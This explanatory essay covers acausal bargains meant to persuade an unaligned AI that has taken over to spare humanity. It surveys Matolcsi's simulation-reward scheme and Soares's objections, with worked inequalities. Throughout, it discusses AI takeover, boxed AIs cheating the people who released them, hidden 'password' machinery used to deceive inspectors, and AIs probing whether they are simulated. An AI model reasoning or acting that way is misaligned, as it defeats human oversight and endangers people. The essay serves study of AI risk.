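# Whether humans must predict a specific unaligned AI to strike an acausal bargain with it

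## The proposed bargain and three meanings of "predicting" the AI

An acausal bargain is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, each acting on what it works out about the other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Some writers on AI risk have applied it to a case in which an unaligned AI, one without the goals its makers intended, has taken control of the world from them and has no reason in its own goals to keep anyone alive. The question is whether humans in other possible worlds, where people kept control of their AI, could give it a reason.

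### The story

Suppose a civilisation much like ours is about to build a very capable AI. In some worlds people keep control, and their descendants spread over a large part of the universe. In the others the AI takes over and would by default use up the Earth and everything else to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal worth nothing to humans. Before anyone knows which will happen, some people promise that if humans keep control, they or their descendants will work out which AIs would have left Earth alone after a takeover, and will give those AIs planets.

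*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how the descendants, here called the paying civilisation, could make this offer. They run simulated histories in which a society builds an AI and loses control of it, and they watch what the AI does. To earn the reward, the AI must stop other dangerous AIs from appearing, leave the humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this early, before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that complies gets 10 planets outside the simulation, a figure Matolcsi says is made up, while one that refuses gets at most a server to run on. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person the AI kills while taking power, but would still give 2 planets to an AI that left only part of humanity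 alive and free.

An AI that really has taken over receives nothing in its own world, but its restraint gets it more of what it wants in another. A paperclip maximiser gives up one planet's worth of paperclips in its own world, and an AI with the same goal gets ten planets' worth in a world where humans won. This is a good trade for the maximiser if it cares about paperclips wherever they are. It is also a good trade for many humans, because the humans who won would hardly miss the planets, while those in the lost world would otherwise die.

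Matolcsi's offer is easy to confuse with a cruder scheme, in which today's engineers would keep an AI in a simulation and hope it never feels sure that it has left. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smart AI would see through that with great confidence. According to a footnote, a superintelligence might still worry "a little" about a larger simulation built by far more advanced beings. Matolcsi's offer targets that worry and involves simulators who command the resources of many galaxies.

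### Where the idea came from

The earliest version of this bargain that Matolcsi knows of is one Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants only to compute some quantity to 400 decimal places and would convert the Earth into computing hardware to do it. He proposed promising publicly that, if a friendly AI arrived instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the hypothetical rogue AI, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and run the copy until it decided whether to convert the Earth. If the copy chose to do so, he would shut it down before it finished the computation. If it chose not to, he would let it finish. The real rogue AI, having read the promise on the internet, could not be sure that it was not the copy. Nelson added a second promise, which leaves the hard thinking to the friendly AI. He would ask it which promise would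 have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one.

*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post about the same scheme, pointed to a human precedent. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga considered Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, in exactly his state of mind, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let this deter him, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. The post also listed ways an AI might be immune to such deterrence. For instance, its makers might have given it a fixed axiom that its world is real, or its goal might concern only things outside any simulation. The blogger thought the scheme was unlikely to work, but likely enough to be worth trying given the stakes.

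Nick Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in a box in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). ("Anthropic" refers here to reasoning about one's own place among possible observers.) The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarise it as the case of an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to do what the simulators would reward. The notes list it with confinement and tripwires as a method for limiting what an AI can do. Later that year, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) discussed actual trade between AIs that can never meet. He suggested building an AI that wants a "cookie", some easily made object such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every region of a very large universe. Distant AIs could make cookies using almost no resources, and in exchange they would gain some influence over what our AI does here.

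Matolcsi describes the simulation story and the acausal bargain as basically the same proposal. Whether an AI would see them that way depends on how it makes decisions.

### Three ways for the AI to decide

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should weigh only what its act would cause. An AI that follows this theory and is certain it is in base reality (the physical world, not a simulation run inside it) will turn the bargain down, because sparing Earth means giving up a planet and has no effect in any world where humans won. But if the AI thinks it might be in a simulated history, the offer becomes tempting on causal grounds alone, since sparing Earth might cause the simulators to give it 10 planets. In replies to comments on his post, Matolcsi says this is why he wants to actually run the simulations, so that the offer also appeals to AIs that don't reason acausally.

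Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. For example, such an agent cooperates in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy, because both will make the same move and each does better if both cooperate, although neither causes the other's choice. An AI that follows this theory can therefore accept the bargain even when it feels sure of being in base reality, since its choice also settles what a faithful copy or an accurate prediction of it does in the world of the civilisation that would reward it. Such a copy or prediction has to exist, because a logical agent has no more reason than a causal one to be generous to a partner who will behave the same way whatever it does.

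An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Suppose a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. An updateless traveller pays anyway, because the driver would not have taken him if he had a policy of not paying. An AI that has just taken over is like the traveller in town, because it already knows that the humans lost. If it thinks that only one world is real and reasons from what it now knows, the humans who would have paid if they had won do not exist. An updateless AI instead considers its options as they stood when either side might still have won, and asks which policy would have produced the most paperclips over both outcomes.

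### When sparing Earth pays

The terms of the bargain can be written as one inequality. Suppose an AI has a linear goal, so each extra planet is worth as much to it as the last, and judges policies in advance, as the updateless agent does. Let p be the chance that humans win, B the total reward, and c the value the AI loses by sparing Earth. Let a be the chance that the reward comes if the AI spares Earth, and b the chance that it comes even if the AI refuses.

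A policy of sparing brings in the reward with probability a in the worlds humans win, and costs c in the worlds the AI wins, for an expected value of paB − (1 − p)c. A policy of refusing brings in pbB and costs nothing. So sparing is the better policy when

pB(a − b) > (1 − p)c.

The quantity a − b is the dependence of the reward on the AI's choice, meaning how much more likely the reward is if the AI spares humanity than if it does not. If p is 0.1 and c is one planet, the right-hand side is 0.9. With a reward of 10 planets, the left-hand side is just a − b, so the dependence has to exceed 0.9, and the civilisation giving the reward must be nearly infallible. With a reward of 100 planets, the dependence only has to exceed 0.09. The table gives the threshold for other values, with c always at one planet.

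| Chance that humans win (p) | Dependence needed for 10 planets | Dependence needed for 100 planets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.1 | above 0.01 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9 | above 0.09 |
| 0.01 | out of reach | above 0.99 |

One cell in the table has no answer because dependence cannot exceed 1. Even if the civilisation offering the reward never makes a mistake, it must offer more than (1 − p)/p planets for each planet the AI gives up, so a total reward of 10 planets is too small once p drops to one in eleven. People disagree about how large p is.

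B is the total reward, however many simulated histories the paying civilisation spreads it over. Suppose it runs N histories containing this same AI and gives B/N planets in each. An AI that has just taken over, and does not know where it is, should put the odds of being in a simulation rather than base reality at pN to 1 − p. Sparing Earth gains it B/N in a simulation and loses it c in base reality, so sparing Earth is worthwhile when pN × B/N is greater than (1 − p)c. The N cancels, leaving the same inequality with a dependence of 1. Matolcsi accepts that, for an AI that maximises expected value, a million simulations at 10 planets each are equivalent to one simulation at 10 million. His offer is also far more generous than it looks, because 10 planets in each of a million histories with the same AI makes B ten million planets.

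The AI's loss from sparing the Earth, c, may also exceed one planet. The quickest way for an AI to begin expanding into space might be to use up the Earth as a factory, and a slower start would put some galaxies permanently out of its reach. Using a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in a hundred million if alien civilisations are expanding towards us. He thinks people now alive care enough about survival to offer rewards of one part in ten million. That is ten times the larger loss, so at p = 0.1 the dependence must exceed 0.9, as it must when the reward for sparing one planet is 10 planets.

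The calculation is different for an AI without a linear goal. An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish some limited task, loses almost nothing by giving up a planet but everything if someone switches it off. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human goals, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared Earth, and give it at most 25% if it refused to cooperate. Sparing Earth might therefore improve its chance of survival by as little as 25 percentage points, but that could be plenty if c is close to zero. Other AIs would not respond to any reward. Bostrom allows that a paperclip maximiser might value only the paperclips it has produced, or might discount the idea that it is in a simulation. B would be worth nothing to such an AI, however many planets B contains.

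### What "predicting" the AI may mean

People who doubt the bargain often object that humans cannot predict the AI they would be dealing with. "Predict" can mean at least three things here, and they bear on the inequality differently.

Predicting the AI can mean identifying in advance which of the systems people might build will take over. Nelson's first promise needed something close to this, since he meant to copy one particular rogue AI with all its beliefs and observations. In his example he could stipulate what the rogue was like. Nobody making such a promise in earnest could do that, and a civilisation that kept control of its AI would have no evidence from a takeover to examine.

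Knowing the AI's goals is different from knowing which AI will be built. Someone might be confident that the AI will want paperclips without any idea who will build it, or might know exactly which system to expect but misjudge what it wants. The AI should count only payments in something it values, so gold obelisks would be worth nothing to an AI that wanted paperclips. Matolcsi's version partly avoids this problem by paying in planets. As with cash, the payer need not know what the recipient will use a planet for. But this requires a recipient that can use the planet, such as an AI let out of a simulation, and some AIs will want things that the payer cannot ethically fund. In those cases Matolcsi would look for a substitute. For example, an AI that loves fox-hunting might accept 30 planets instead of 10 on condition that the foxes are robots without feelings.

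Approximate knowledge of goals may be enough when each guess takes few resources. Bostrom's distant AIs don't need to know exactly which file, or "cookie", our AI wants, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different ones, each for no more than the price of a floppy disk, and count on one being right. Planets take far more resources, so a civilisation that has to cover a thousand possible goals with separate rewards must provide a thousand rewards or make each one smaller.

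Finally, predicting the AI can mean making the reward depend on its choice. The difference a − b measures this dependence, and it is the only one of the three meanings that the inequality itself requires. Knowing the AI's goals or naming the AI is not enough, because the reward could still be unconditional. If a civilisation built paperclips for every paperclip maximiser, whether or not it would have spared anyone, a would equal b and no maximiser would have a reason to change its plans. People often make a reward depend on a choice while knowing very little about the chooser. An examiner can set a paper without knowing who will sit it or what they want from the result, and the marks will still depend on the answers.

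Unlike an examiner, who reads the scripts, the paying civilisation never sees what the AI did in the world it won, and has to rely on a copy, a simulation or an inference. The bargain can still work if these are fairly unreliable. Suppose the civilisation has a probability r of judging correctly whether an AI would spare Earth, and r is the same for AIs that would and AIs that wouldn't. If it pays only the AIs it judges would spare Earth, those that would are paid with probability a = r and those that wouldn't with probability b = 1 − r, so the dependence is 2r − 1. At p = 0.1 and a cost of one planet, the judgements must be right more than 95% of the time if the reward is 10 planets, but only a little under 55% of the time if it is 100 planets.

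The phrase "whichever the AI would do" is essential because a civilisation can predict accurately just by knowing what AIs are generally like. If nine AIs in ten refuse, a civilisation that assumes all of them refuse will be right nine times out of ten. Its dependence will be zero, because it would have reached the same verdict on any given AI had that AI chosen otherwise. Dependence requires that the verdict that determines the reward follow the choice of the specific AI deciding whether to spare Earth.

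Soares and Matolcsi disagree about whether the surviving civilisation can make its reward depend on the AI's choice without first identifying the AI or knowing its goals. Soares doubts it, because the survivors would struggle to work out what had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi thinks sampling from the AIs that societies like ours might build would be enough.

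## The case that humans must understand the particular AI

Soares argued against bargains of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), two years before Matolcsi's post. He was answering people who had learned a little logical decision theory and concluded that agents who follow it are friendly to one another. One of them had suggested on Twitter that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. Soares replies that such an agent cooperates only if cooperating gets it more paperclips, which requires the other side to behave differently depending on what the agent is going to do. He doubts that humans can do this without understanding the particular AI in great detail.

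### Newcomb's problem

Soares begins with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle. A predictor sets two boxes in front of a player, who may take box A alone or both boxes. Box B contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in box A if it expected the player to take only A, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer change what is in A, and B adds $1,000 either way. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes only A, because the predictor filled the box by working out what the agent's decision procedure would choose. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* sets out an early theory in this family, and an agent that follows it also takes only A.

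The predictor does not have to be good at its job. Let q be the probability that it predicts correctly, whichever choice the player makes. Taking box A alone is worth q × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 plus (1 − q) × $1,000,000, since the million is there only if the predictor got it wrong. Taking one box is therefore better when

1,000,000 × (2q − 1) > 1,000,

which means that q must be above 0.5005. This is the 50.05% accuracy Soares gives for a player to whom each dollar is worth as much as the last. As in the paying civilisation's case, 2q − 1 is the dependence, and it only has to exceed one in a thousand because the million is a thousand times what the player gives up.

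A predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough, which seems encouraging for anyone hoping to bargain with an AI, but something must still make the prediction depend on the player's choice. Soares imagines a being called Omicron who puts the million in box A regardless of what the player will do, and then offers the usual choice. The logical agent takes both boxes. This surprises a causal agent, who had heard that logical agents take only one.

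Philosophers still dispute whether logical decision theories are right. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because doing so guarantees the player $1,000 more, even though most people who reason this way leave with only $1,000. Soares assumes the decision theory most favorable to the bargain and argues that the bargain still fails.

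### The rock that cooperates

His best-known illustration uses the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. A logical agent and its exact copy cooperate and score 3 each. But if the agent plays against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does, so the agent defects and scores 5 instead of 3.

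Humans who release an AI without being able to tell what it will do are in the position of the rock. They may mean well, and may even have read about decision theory and hope that the AI will return the favour. But if they would have released the AI whether or not it would return the favour, none of this gives it a reason to do so.

Soares allows one exception. Suppose that one opponent in ten is a rock, and the other nine cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that cooperates with rocks then scores 3 in every game. An agent that exploits rocks scores 5 against them but only 1 against everyone else, for an average of 1.4. With these scores, cooperating with rocks gives a higher average if more than half of the opponents are of the second kind, so how a logical agent treats a rock depends on which other opponents it expects to meet.

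Soares thinks the universe doesn't contain enough such punishers to protect humanity. A paperclip maximiser would weight its possible partners by how many paperclips they could bring it, and a species that carelessly hands over its whole part of the universe would bring it a great many. Aliens who objected on principle would have to withhold trade worth more than the human share, and he doubts that many aliens object to exploiting rocks at all. He offers no further evidence about aliens, and nobody else has any, so the exception remains open in theory but gives humans little to plan around.

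A commenter on the post suggested that an updateless agent might treat people well even if they could predict nothing about it. The agent might reason from a point before it knew which agent it was, and so give some weight to the possibility of having been one of the humans. The commenter had not thought about the idea for long and said it could be crazy. Another commenter saw no reason to expect an AI to reason this way before it took over the world, since taking over would not require it.

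### A paperclip maximiser in a box

The rock has nothing to withhold, but humans might. Suppose someone has a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and holds the only key. The AI gets no paperclips if it stays inside, so the person seems to have something to sell, and could ask for half the universe in return for opening the box. (By "universe" Soares means the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach before cosmic expansion or aliens stopped it.)

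Soares first answers that the AI "hacks through you like butter". He then says that in real life some bureaucratic process would hold the key, and would turn it because a competitor was close behind. He sets both problems aside because he thinks the sale would fail even if an incorruptible person held the key.

The AI fulfils its side of the bargain last. It gets out, expands through space for a very long time, and only then decides whether to hand over half the universe. By then it can work out whether the person who released it would have kept it confined if it had been going to cheat. The person might have reasoned, "I don't fully understand this mind, but it looks like the sort that keeps bargains, so there's a 50% chance that I get half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than I can expect from the next AI that somebody builds." Many treacherous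 AIs would look the same to this person and would be released on the same reasoning. The AI can see this, so it keeps everything, which means the person's expected share was never a quarter.

Soares makes the argument in words, but a short calculation shows how much the humans would have to know. Let s be the probability that they release an AI that is going to cheat, and s + d the probability that they release one that is going to keep its word. Then d is the dependence of their decision on the AI's choice. Let e be the share of the universe they ask for. If the AI has a linear goal and gets nothing while it is locked up, cheating is worth s to it, and honesty is worth (s + d)(1 − e). It honours the deal only when

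(s + d)(1 − e) > s.

If the bargain is for half the universe, the humans must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a cheat (s + d > 2s). The table gives the lowest release rate for honest AIs at which honesty is worthwhile.

| Share the humans ask for | If they release 10% of cheats | If they release 30% of cheats | If they release 50% of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | above 20% | above 60% | out of reach |
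| One tenth | above 11.1% | above 33.3% | above 55.6% |
| One hundredth | above 10.1% | above 30.3% | above 50.5% |

Humans who release half of all cheats cannot get half the universe, even if they release every honest AI. They can ask for almost anything if they release no cheats and at least some honest AIs. Keeping cheats contained therefore matters more than releasing every honest AI. But in Soares's story, a person who never releases any AI because they cannot tell honest ones from cheats will eventually be killed by an AI that someone else released.

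The humans would also have to know what share the AI was really offering, and hold out for a fair one. If a rival team were close behind with a similar design, the rival's AI might undercut the humans. The boxed AI could then strike a logical deal with that AI and leave the humans out.

### The parts humans cannot read

An honest AI in the box would want to be easy to read, so that the humans could see it was honest. But a treacherous AI has even more to gain by appearing easy to read, since it ends up with the whole universe instead of half. If the humans have a huge set of numerical weights that they mostly cannot interpret, a treacherous AI can make every argument an honest one could. Soares concludes that the humans would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to see that it had no way of fooling them.

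He gives an example of what the parts humans did not understand might contain. Suppose the AI can edit its own mind and adds machinery to a part of it that humans find obscure. The machinery makes the AI cooperate only with those who have examined it closely enough to discover a password, "potato". The humans look the AI over, find that it mostly resembles an agent that keeps logical bargains, and attribute the rest to complexity. An alien superintelligence looks at the same mind, sees what the extra machinery is for, and finds the password, so the AI cooperates with the alien and cheats the humans.

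The AI in this example would lose few future partners by becoming known for cheating, because its more capable partners can verify that it will deal honestly with them. It cheats only those who could not have checked. The humans may be right about the AI in general, since it follows logical decision theory and keeps bargains with agents who can read it, but they have not established how it will treat them, which is what they needed to know.

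Some aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that carried such a password, either on principle or because the extra parts made the AI slightly too complicated for them to understand. Soares does not know how much obscurity would be best for the AI, because each added part scares off some partners while letting it exploit others. He would be surprised if alien superintelligences found a few extra parts hard to understand. And if many species release AIs without checking them properly, the AI could gain a great deal by exploiting those species.

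### Why anyone who could check would not need the deal

Soares says that if humans did understand the AI that well, they ought to use what they had learned to build a friendly one. He thinks that understanding an alien mind this deeply probably requires solving most of the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

Soares argues that the bargain would be redundant by describing a procedure with no logical bargaining. Humans build a superintelligence without controlling its goals, and it ends up wanting paperclips. They keep it suspended on a disk unless it writes the code for a second AI that they can verify will spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the other 99.9% on what humanity would want on reflection. If it refuses, they store it and try another. Humans who can verify that an AI will carry out a promise can use this procedure to keep nearly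 everything, so they don't need the logical bargain. If they can't verify that an AI will help them unconditionally, they have no hope of verifying that it will help them because of a complicated deal.

Checking a mind could be much easier than designing one, just as checking the answer to a puzzle is often easier than finding it. The procedure already allows for this, since the captive AI does the designing and the humans only check. Humans could also plausibly check a narrow promise, such as leaving Earth alone, long before they could check that an AI was good in general. But that wouldn't justify the boxed bargain, because if they can verify that an AI will leave Earth alone as part of a deal, they can look for one that will do so without a deal.

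Humans would also have difficulty specifying the terms of the deal. Soares imagines humans who simply want diamonds and ask for half the universe in that form. The AI does not think in English, so it needs to be told what "diamonds" means. "Four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" is still ambiguous, and if the AI guesses wrong, the result might be worth almost nothing to the humans. They could instead ask it to make them smarter and consult them later, but then they would have to specify what "smarter" means. Labelled examples are no safer, because the AI may learn from them to produce what people would label good, which includes things that only look good. The humans would need to find the right concept inside the AI's mind and confirm that its commitment referred to that concept and that the commitment bound the whole mind.

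A commenter found part of this puzzling, since a superintelligence would surely know what people had meant. Someone replied that the AI's goals would follow what the humans' data actually pointed at, which can differ from what they intended. An AI can know what its makers meant without caring about it. In a bargain, though, it has a reason to care, because it would be rewarded for doing what they meant. Its knowledge of their intentions would then be useful, provided the humans could tell whether it had acted on them. The difficulty with wording is therefore less serious than it first appears, and is mostly a difficulty with checking what the AI did.

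### A good average is not enough

Soares thinks humans would probably judge AIs better than chance even without understanding any single one in depth. He imagines showing reviewers, whom no AI could manipulate, programs drawn at random from the AIs that humanity might plausibly build first, and expects them to approve aligned programs rather more often than unaligned ones. But judgements that are accurate on average do not by themselves give an unaligned AI any reason to behave well. The decision to release a particular AI, which he calls number 6098723094, can influence that AI only if the decision depends on whether the AI would keep its side of the bargain. Reviewers who go by reassuring training records, or by code in a familiar style, would give this AI the same verdict whether or not it meant to do so.

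The distinction matters most when the humans ask for very little. Soares's imaginary opponent suggests settling for a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. Suppose the humans ask for a share e and have some chance of reading the AI correctly. If they do, they release it only if it will hand over the share. Otherwise, they release it whatever it intends. An honest AI always gets out and keeps everything but e. An AI that plans to cheat gets out only if the humans fail to read it correctly, and then it keeps everything. Honesty is therefore the better choice when the chance of a correct reading is greater than e. For one star system, a chance just over one in a trillion trillion would be enough, and it may seem that no AI could rule out a chance so small.

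Soares thinks a superintelligence could tell whether humans had really read it correctly. He says this would take evidence equivalent to about 75 independent coin tosses, though the figure is nearer 80, since 75 halvings only reduce a probability to about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. An AI prepared to use a star's worth of resources to study humans could scan their brains, check the record of how they inspected it, and see that they had missed the password or looked in the wrong place. Humans who had really read the AI correctly would also have left traces. He thinks people balk at such tiny probabilities only because humans are never this sure of anything.

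An updateless AI would not be more generous. It might decide in advance to keep the bargain with humans who had understood it and to cheat those who had only guessed. If it could tell the two groups apart afterwards, it would lose nothing with the first and gain a star system from the second. The argument therefore depends on how well it could tell them apart.

Eighty coin tosses' worth of evidence is easier to get than it sounds if the pieces are independent, because each one halves the remaining doubt, but it is far harder to get if they can all be wrong for the same reason. A hundred brain scans would not help much if the AI's theory of how brains make decisions were mistaken, or if someone had fabricated the scans. The AI would also have to get the chance of any such shared error below 10⁻²⁴, and Soares does not explain how. He presents the claim as a guess and says his numbers may be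 wrong.

An AI also needs more evidence to refuse a smaller request with confidence. By the reasoning above, it could refuse a request for a millionth of its resources after about 20 halvings of evidence that the humans were guessing, and a request for a trillionth after about 40. One commenter agreed with Soares that decision theory would not win humans a large part of the universe, but complained that much of his post argued about half of it, when the question was whether an AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people. Soares concedes that an AI with a nonlinear goal, such as protecting its own reward signal, might put little value on its last star system. He can imagine such an AI giving up a few kilograms of matter to run human minds, but he guesses it would give nothing.

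### An argument about the prisoner's dilemma

The same disagreement came up in the comments, this time over whether building an AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Wei Dai, who had argued about decision theory with Yudkowsky some fifteen years earlier, thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the belief that Soares was attacking. Yudkowsky's old position seemed to imply that a human could cooperate with a logical agent in a single round of the dilemma. If so, and if alignment proved impossible, humanity could "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence, which should cooperate in return by treating people well.

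Another commenter answered that this would follow only if humans had made their decision to build the AI depend on how it would treat them. Humanity cannot currently base its choice of whether to build a superintelligence, or which one to build, on what that system would later do. The commenter concluded that the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma fails and that the AI would be right to defect, as it would against the rock.

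Wei Dai rejected the argument about definitions. The standard dilemma deliberately prevents each prisoner from observing what the other does. Yudkowsky had added the idea that the players might still condition on each other by simulation or logical inference. Two players who can't do this are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but they will probably both defect. The commenter replied that players normally at least know whom they are playing against, and that there is no hope of coordinating with a mind one knows nothing about.

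Wei Dai is right about the definition, but the point does not help humanity. He did not think humans could predict a superintelligence well enough either, and believed Yudkowsky had once been too optimistic about this. In the original debate, he had argued that smart players should defect against players too dim to simulate them, because the dim players' choices do not depend on the smart players' choices. This is close to what Soares now says about the rock. Yudkowsky explained that by a "dumb" player he had meant one who could still simulate other players faithfully, and that he had not realised the discussion was about humans. Wei Dai pointed to an old comment in which Yudkowsky seemed to have a human in mind, Wei Dai himself. The commenter expected that an AI would be glad to trade with humans who could reliably predict its behaviour and build only AIs that would reward them. Nobody in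 the exchange denied that the bargain would work if humans' choices depended on the AI's, or claimed that they now do.

### Survivors who do not know what killed the others

Elsewhere in the comments, someone proposed a bargain much closer to Matolcsi's. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and humanity may align its AI in some of the branches near ours. Unless alignment is close to impossible, those branches should carry roughly as much weight as the ones where it fails. The commenter asked whether the people who succeed could trade with the AIs that took over in the other branches.

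Soares first doubted that the survivors would want to bargain. They could already spend their half of the universe on a good life for themselves, and he guessed that one big flourishing universe would be worth more than two small ones. Another commenter called this "astronomically wrong", because they thought two rooms with a trillion people each were virtually as good as one room with two trillion. Soares's guess is also irrelevant to a bargain in which the survivors give up only a few planets.

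His other objection is about prediction, since not every unaligned AI would want paperclips. He describes something more like 1% of branches surviving, 1% making paperclips, 1% making giant gold obelisks, and so on, than 1% surviving and 99% making paperclips. The survivors would find it hard to work out exactly what had killed the others, and they would have a great many AIs to trade with. If they built only paperclips, they would be sparing people in just one of the 99 lost branches.

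This objection concerns the AI's identity and goals, not whether what humans give depends on the AI's choice. It is a matter of efficiency and degree, and Soares treats it that way. He allows that the survivors might spend some stars on a mixture of the goals that human-built AIs would plausibly have, and that people in many lost branches might each get an asteroid in exchange. This would require little loss in trading, steeply diminishing returns to extra resources, and enough visibility between the branches. He thought it looked "pretty dicey", which is much weaker than what he says about the box.

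### Humans now and a civilisation later

Most of Soares's post is about people alive today, or people very like them, deciding whether to let an AI out. They have its code but cannot read most of it, and they must decide before seeing what it will do. The password and the calculation about the box both describe their position. A civilisation with the resources of many galaxies might instead run the AI and watch what it does, without having to interpret its weights.

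The argument about devils and angels also does not apply to such a civilisation. The humans with the box can use their understanding of minds to build a friendly AI instead of making the deal. The descendants of the winners may already have a friendly AI, or know how to build one, but they cannot send it to a world where an unaligned AI has taken over, so their skill does not make the bargain unnecessary there.

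The 10⁻²⁴ argument also loses much of its force. An AI that has taken over can scan the people who released it and establish that they were guessing, but it can't scan the descendants of people who won in a different world. Those descendants may live millions of years later and know vastly more, and the AI would have to estimate by reasoning alone what they could do.

Soares considers a plan in which humans later run many copies of the AI, but those humans are in the same world as the AI. They promise to use their half of the universe to run the copies, and to give a copy 1% of the universe if it is good to them. By his count, the AI gets 0.51 of the universe if it hands over half and collects the reward. If it takes everything, it gets the whole universe and the humans never run any copies. In Matolcsi's version, the AI cannot cancel the reward by taking everything, because the people who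 would provide it are in a world the AI did not win.

Soares says little about whether simulators beyond our world could understand the AI. He argues instead that the AI would recognise base reality, that it would not give in to threats, and that few simulators would care enough about humanity in particular to offer the AI anything. Two parts of his case still apply to a civilisation that can run any mind it likes. It has to decide which of the many possible AIs to run, and what it gives the AI has to depend on what the AI that actually took over would do.

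## The case that a range of possible AIs is enough

Matolcsi's civilisation would let each simulated society train its own AI, rather than picking which AIs to run, and would deal with whichever AIs resulted. Nobody has to work out which AI killed the people in some other branch, or list what AIs might want. Someone still has to predict what an AI would do, but they can do so long after the promise, by running the AI.

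### From training to payment

As *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes it, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The civilisation builds a large number of worlds, each with a society on the verge of building AI. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be convincing enough. If they aren't, the civilisation could set aside real planets, let life evolve there under a sky of fake stars, and monitor everything with tiny robots.
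2. Each society trains its AI. If the AI turns out unaligned and takes over, the history becomes what will be called a sampled run.
3. The civilisation watches what the AI does next. Harming people counts as refusing the offer. So does testing whether the world is a simulation before making the promise to humanity binding, for example by building much smarter successors, colonising space on a large scale, or running computations meant to strain the simulators' hardware.
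4. If the AI seems to have complied, superintelligent advisers check that it and its successors really will never harm the humans.
5. The simulators reveal themselves and pay that AI its planets.

An AI may find it hard to rewrite its own goals reliably, since this amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He would also reward a highly capable AI that deliberately doesn't scheme and lets its makers train it to be aligned, because otherwise an AI would have to take over to earn anything. The civilisation would save a copy of the AI from before the training changed its values, revive it outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

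Although the civilisation deals with a range of AIs, it rewards each one for what that AI did. If two sampled runs both produce paperclip maximisers and only one spares its humans, only that one gets planets. The civilisation needs the range only to make sure that the AIs it runs include ones like the AI that took over our world.

### Why the number of goals drops out

Soares objected that the AIs in branches where humanity lost would want many different things, so the survivors would have too many partners to reward. Matolcsi answers in a footnote that if the survivors' descendants can "relatively accurately sample from the distribution of possible human-created unaligned AI values", any given goal will turn up about as often among the AIs they reward as among the AIs that really take over. He thinks a civilisation that can simulate how the AIs come about could easily do this sampling, but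 he is a little worried that he has the argument wrong, because acausal reasoning is hard.

We can extend the inequality from the first section to check this. A goal type is the set of all possible AIs that want the same thing, such as paperclips. Let qᵢ be the fraction of lost worlds that type i takes over, and sᵢ the fraction of sampled runs that it takes over. B is now the total fund that the civilisation sets aside for all types, spread evenly over the runs. As before, p is the chance that humans win, c is the AI's loss from sparing Earth, and a − b is how much the reward depends on the AI's choice.

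Consider the choice of type i before anyone knows who will win. In the worlds where humans win, its share of the fund is sᵢB, and a policy of sparing Earth raises what it can expect to receive by sᵢB(a − b). In the lost worlds, type i is in charge only a fraction qᵢ of the time, so the policy costs it qᵢc on average. Sparing Earth is therefore the better policy when

p × sᵢ × B(a − b) > (1 − p) × qᵢ × c.

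If the sample is accurate, sᵢ equals qᵢ and the two cancel. This leaves pB(a − b) > (1 − p)c, the same condition as for a single AI, with the same B, however many goal types there are. The civilisation has to make each reward smaller when it covers more goals, but the smaller rewards are still enough because each type also gives up less. With a thousand equally common goals, each type can expect only a thousandth of the fund, and it has to give up a planet in only a thousandth of the lost worlds.

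In Soares's own example, there are 99 lost branches for every surviving one, and the AI in each lost branch has a different goal. With p at 0.01 and c at one planet, each of these AIs needs to expect slightly more than one planet, so the survivors could protect the people in all 99 branches by giving up just over 99 planets. They would need to give up the same number if all 99 AIs wanted paperclips. If the AIs have 99 different goals and the survivors build only paperclips, they save only one branch, but they give up only a little over one planet. The number of planets given up per branch saved is the same in each case.

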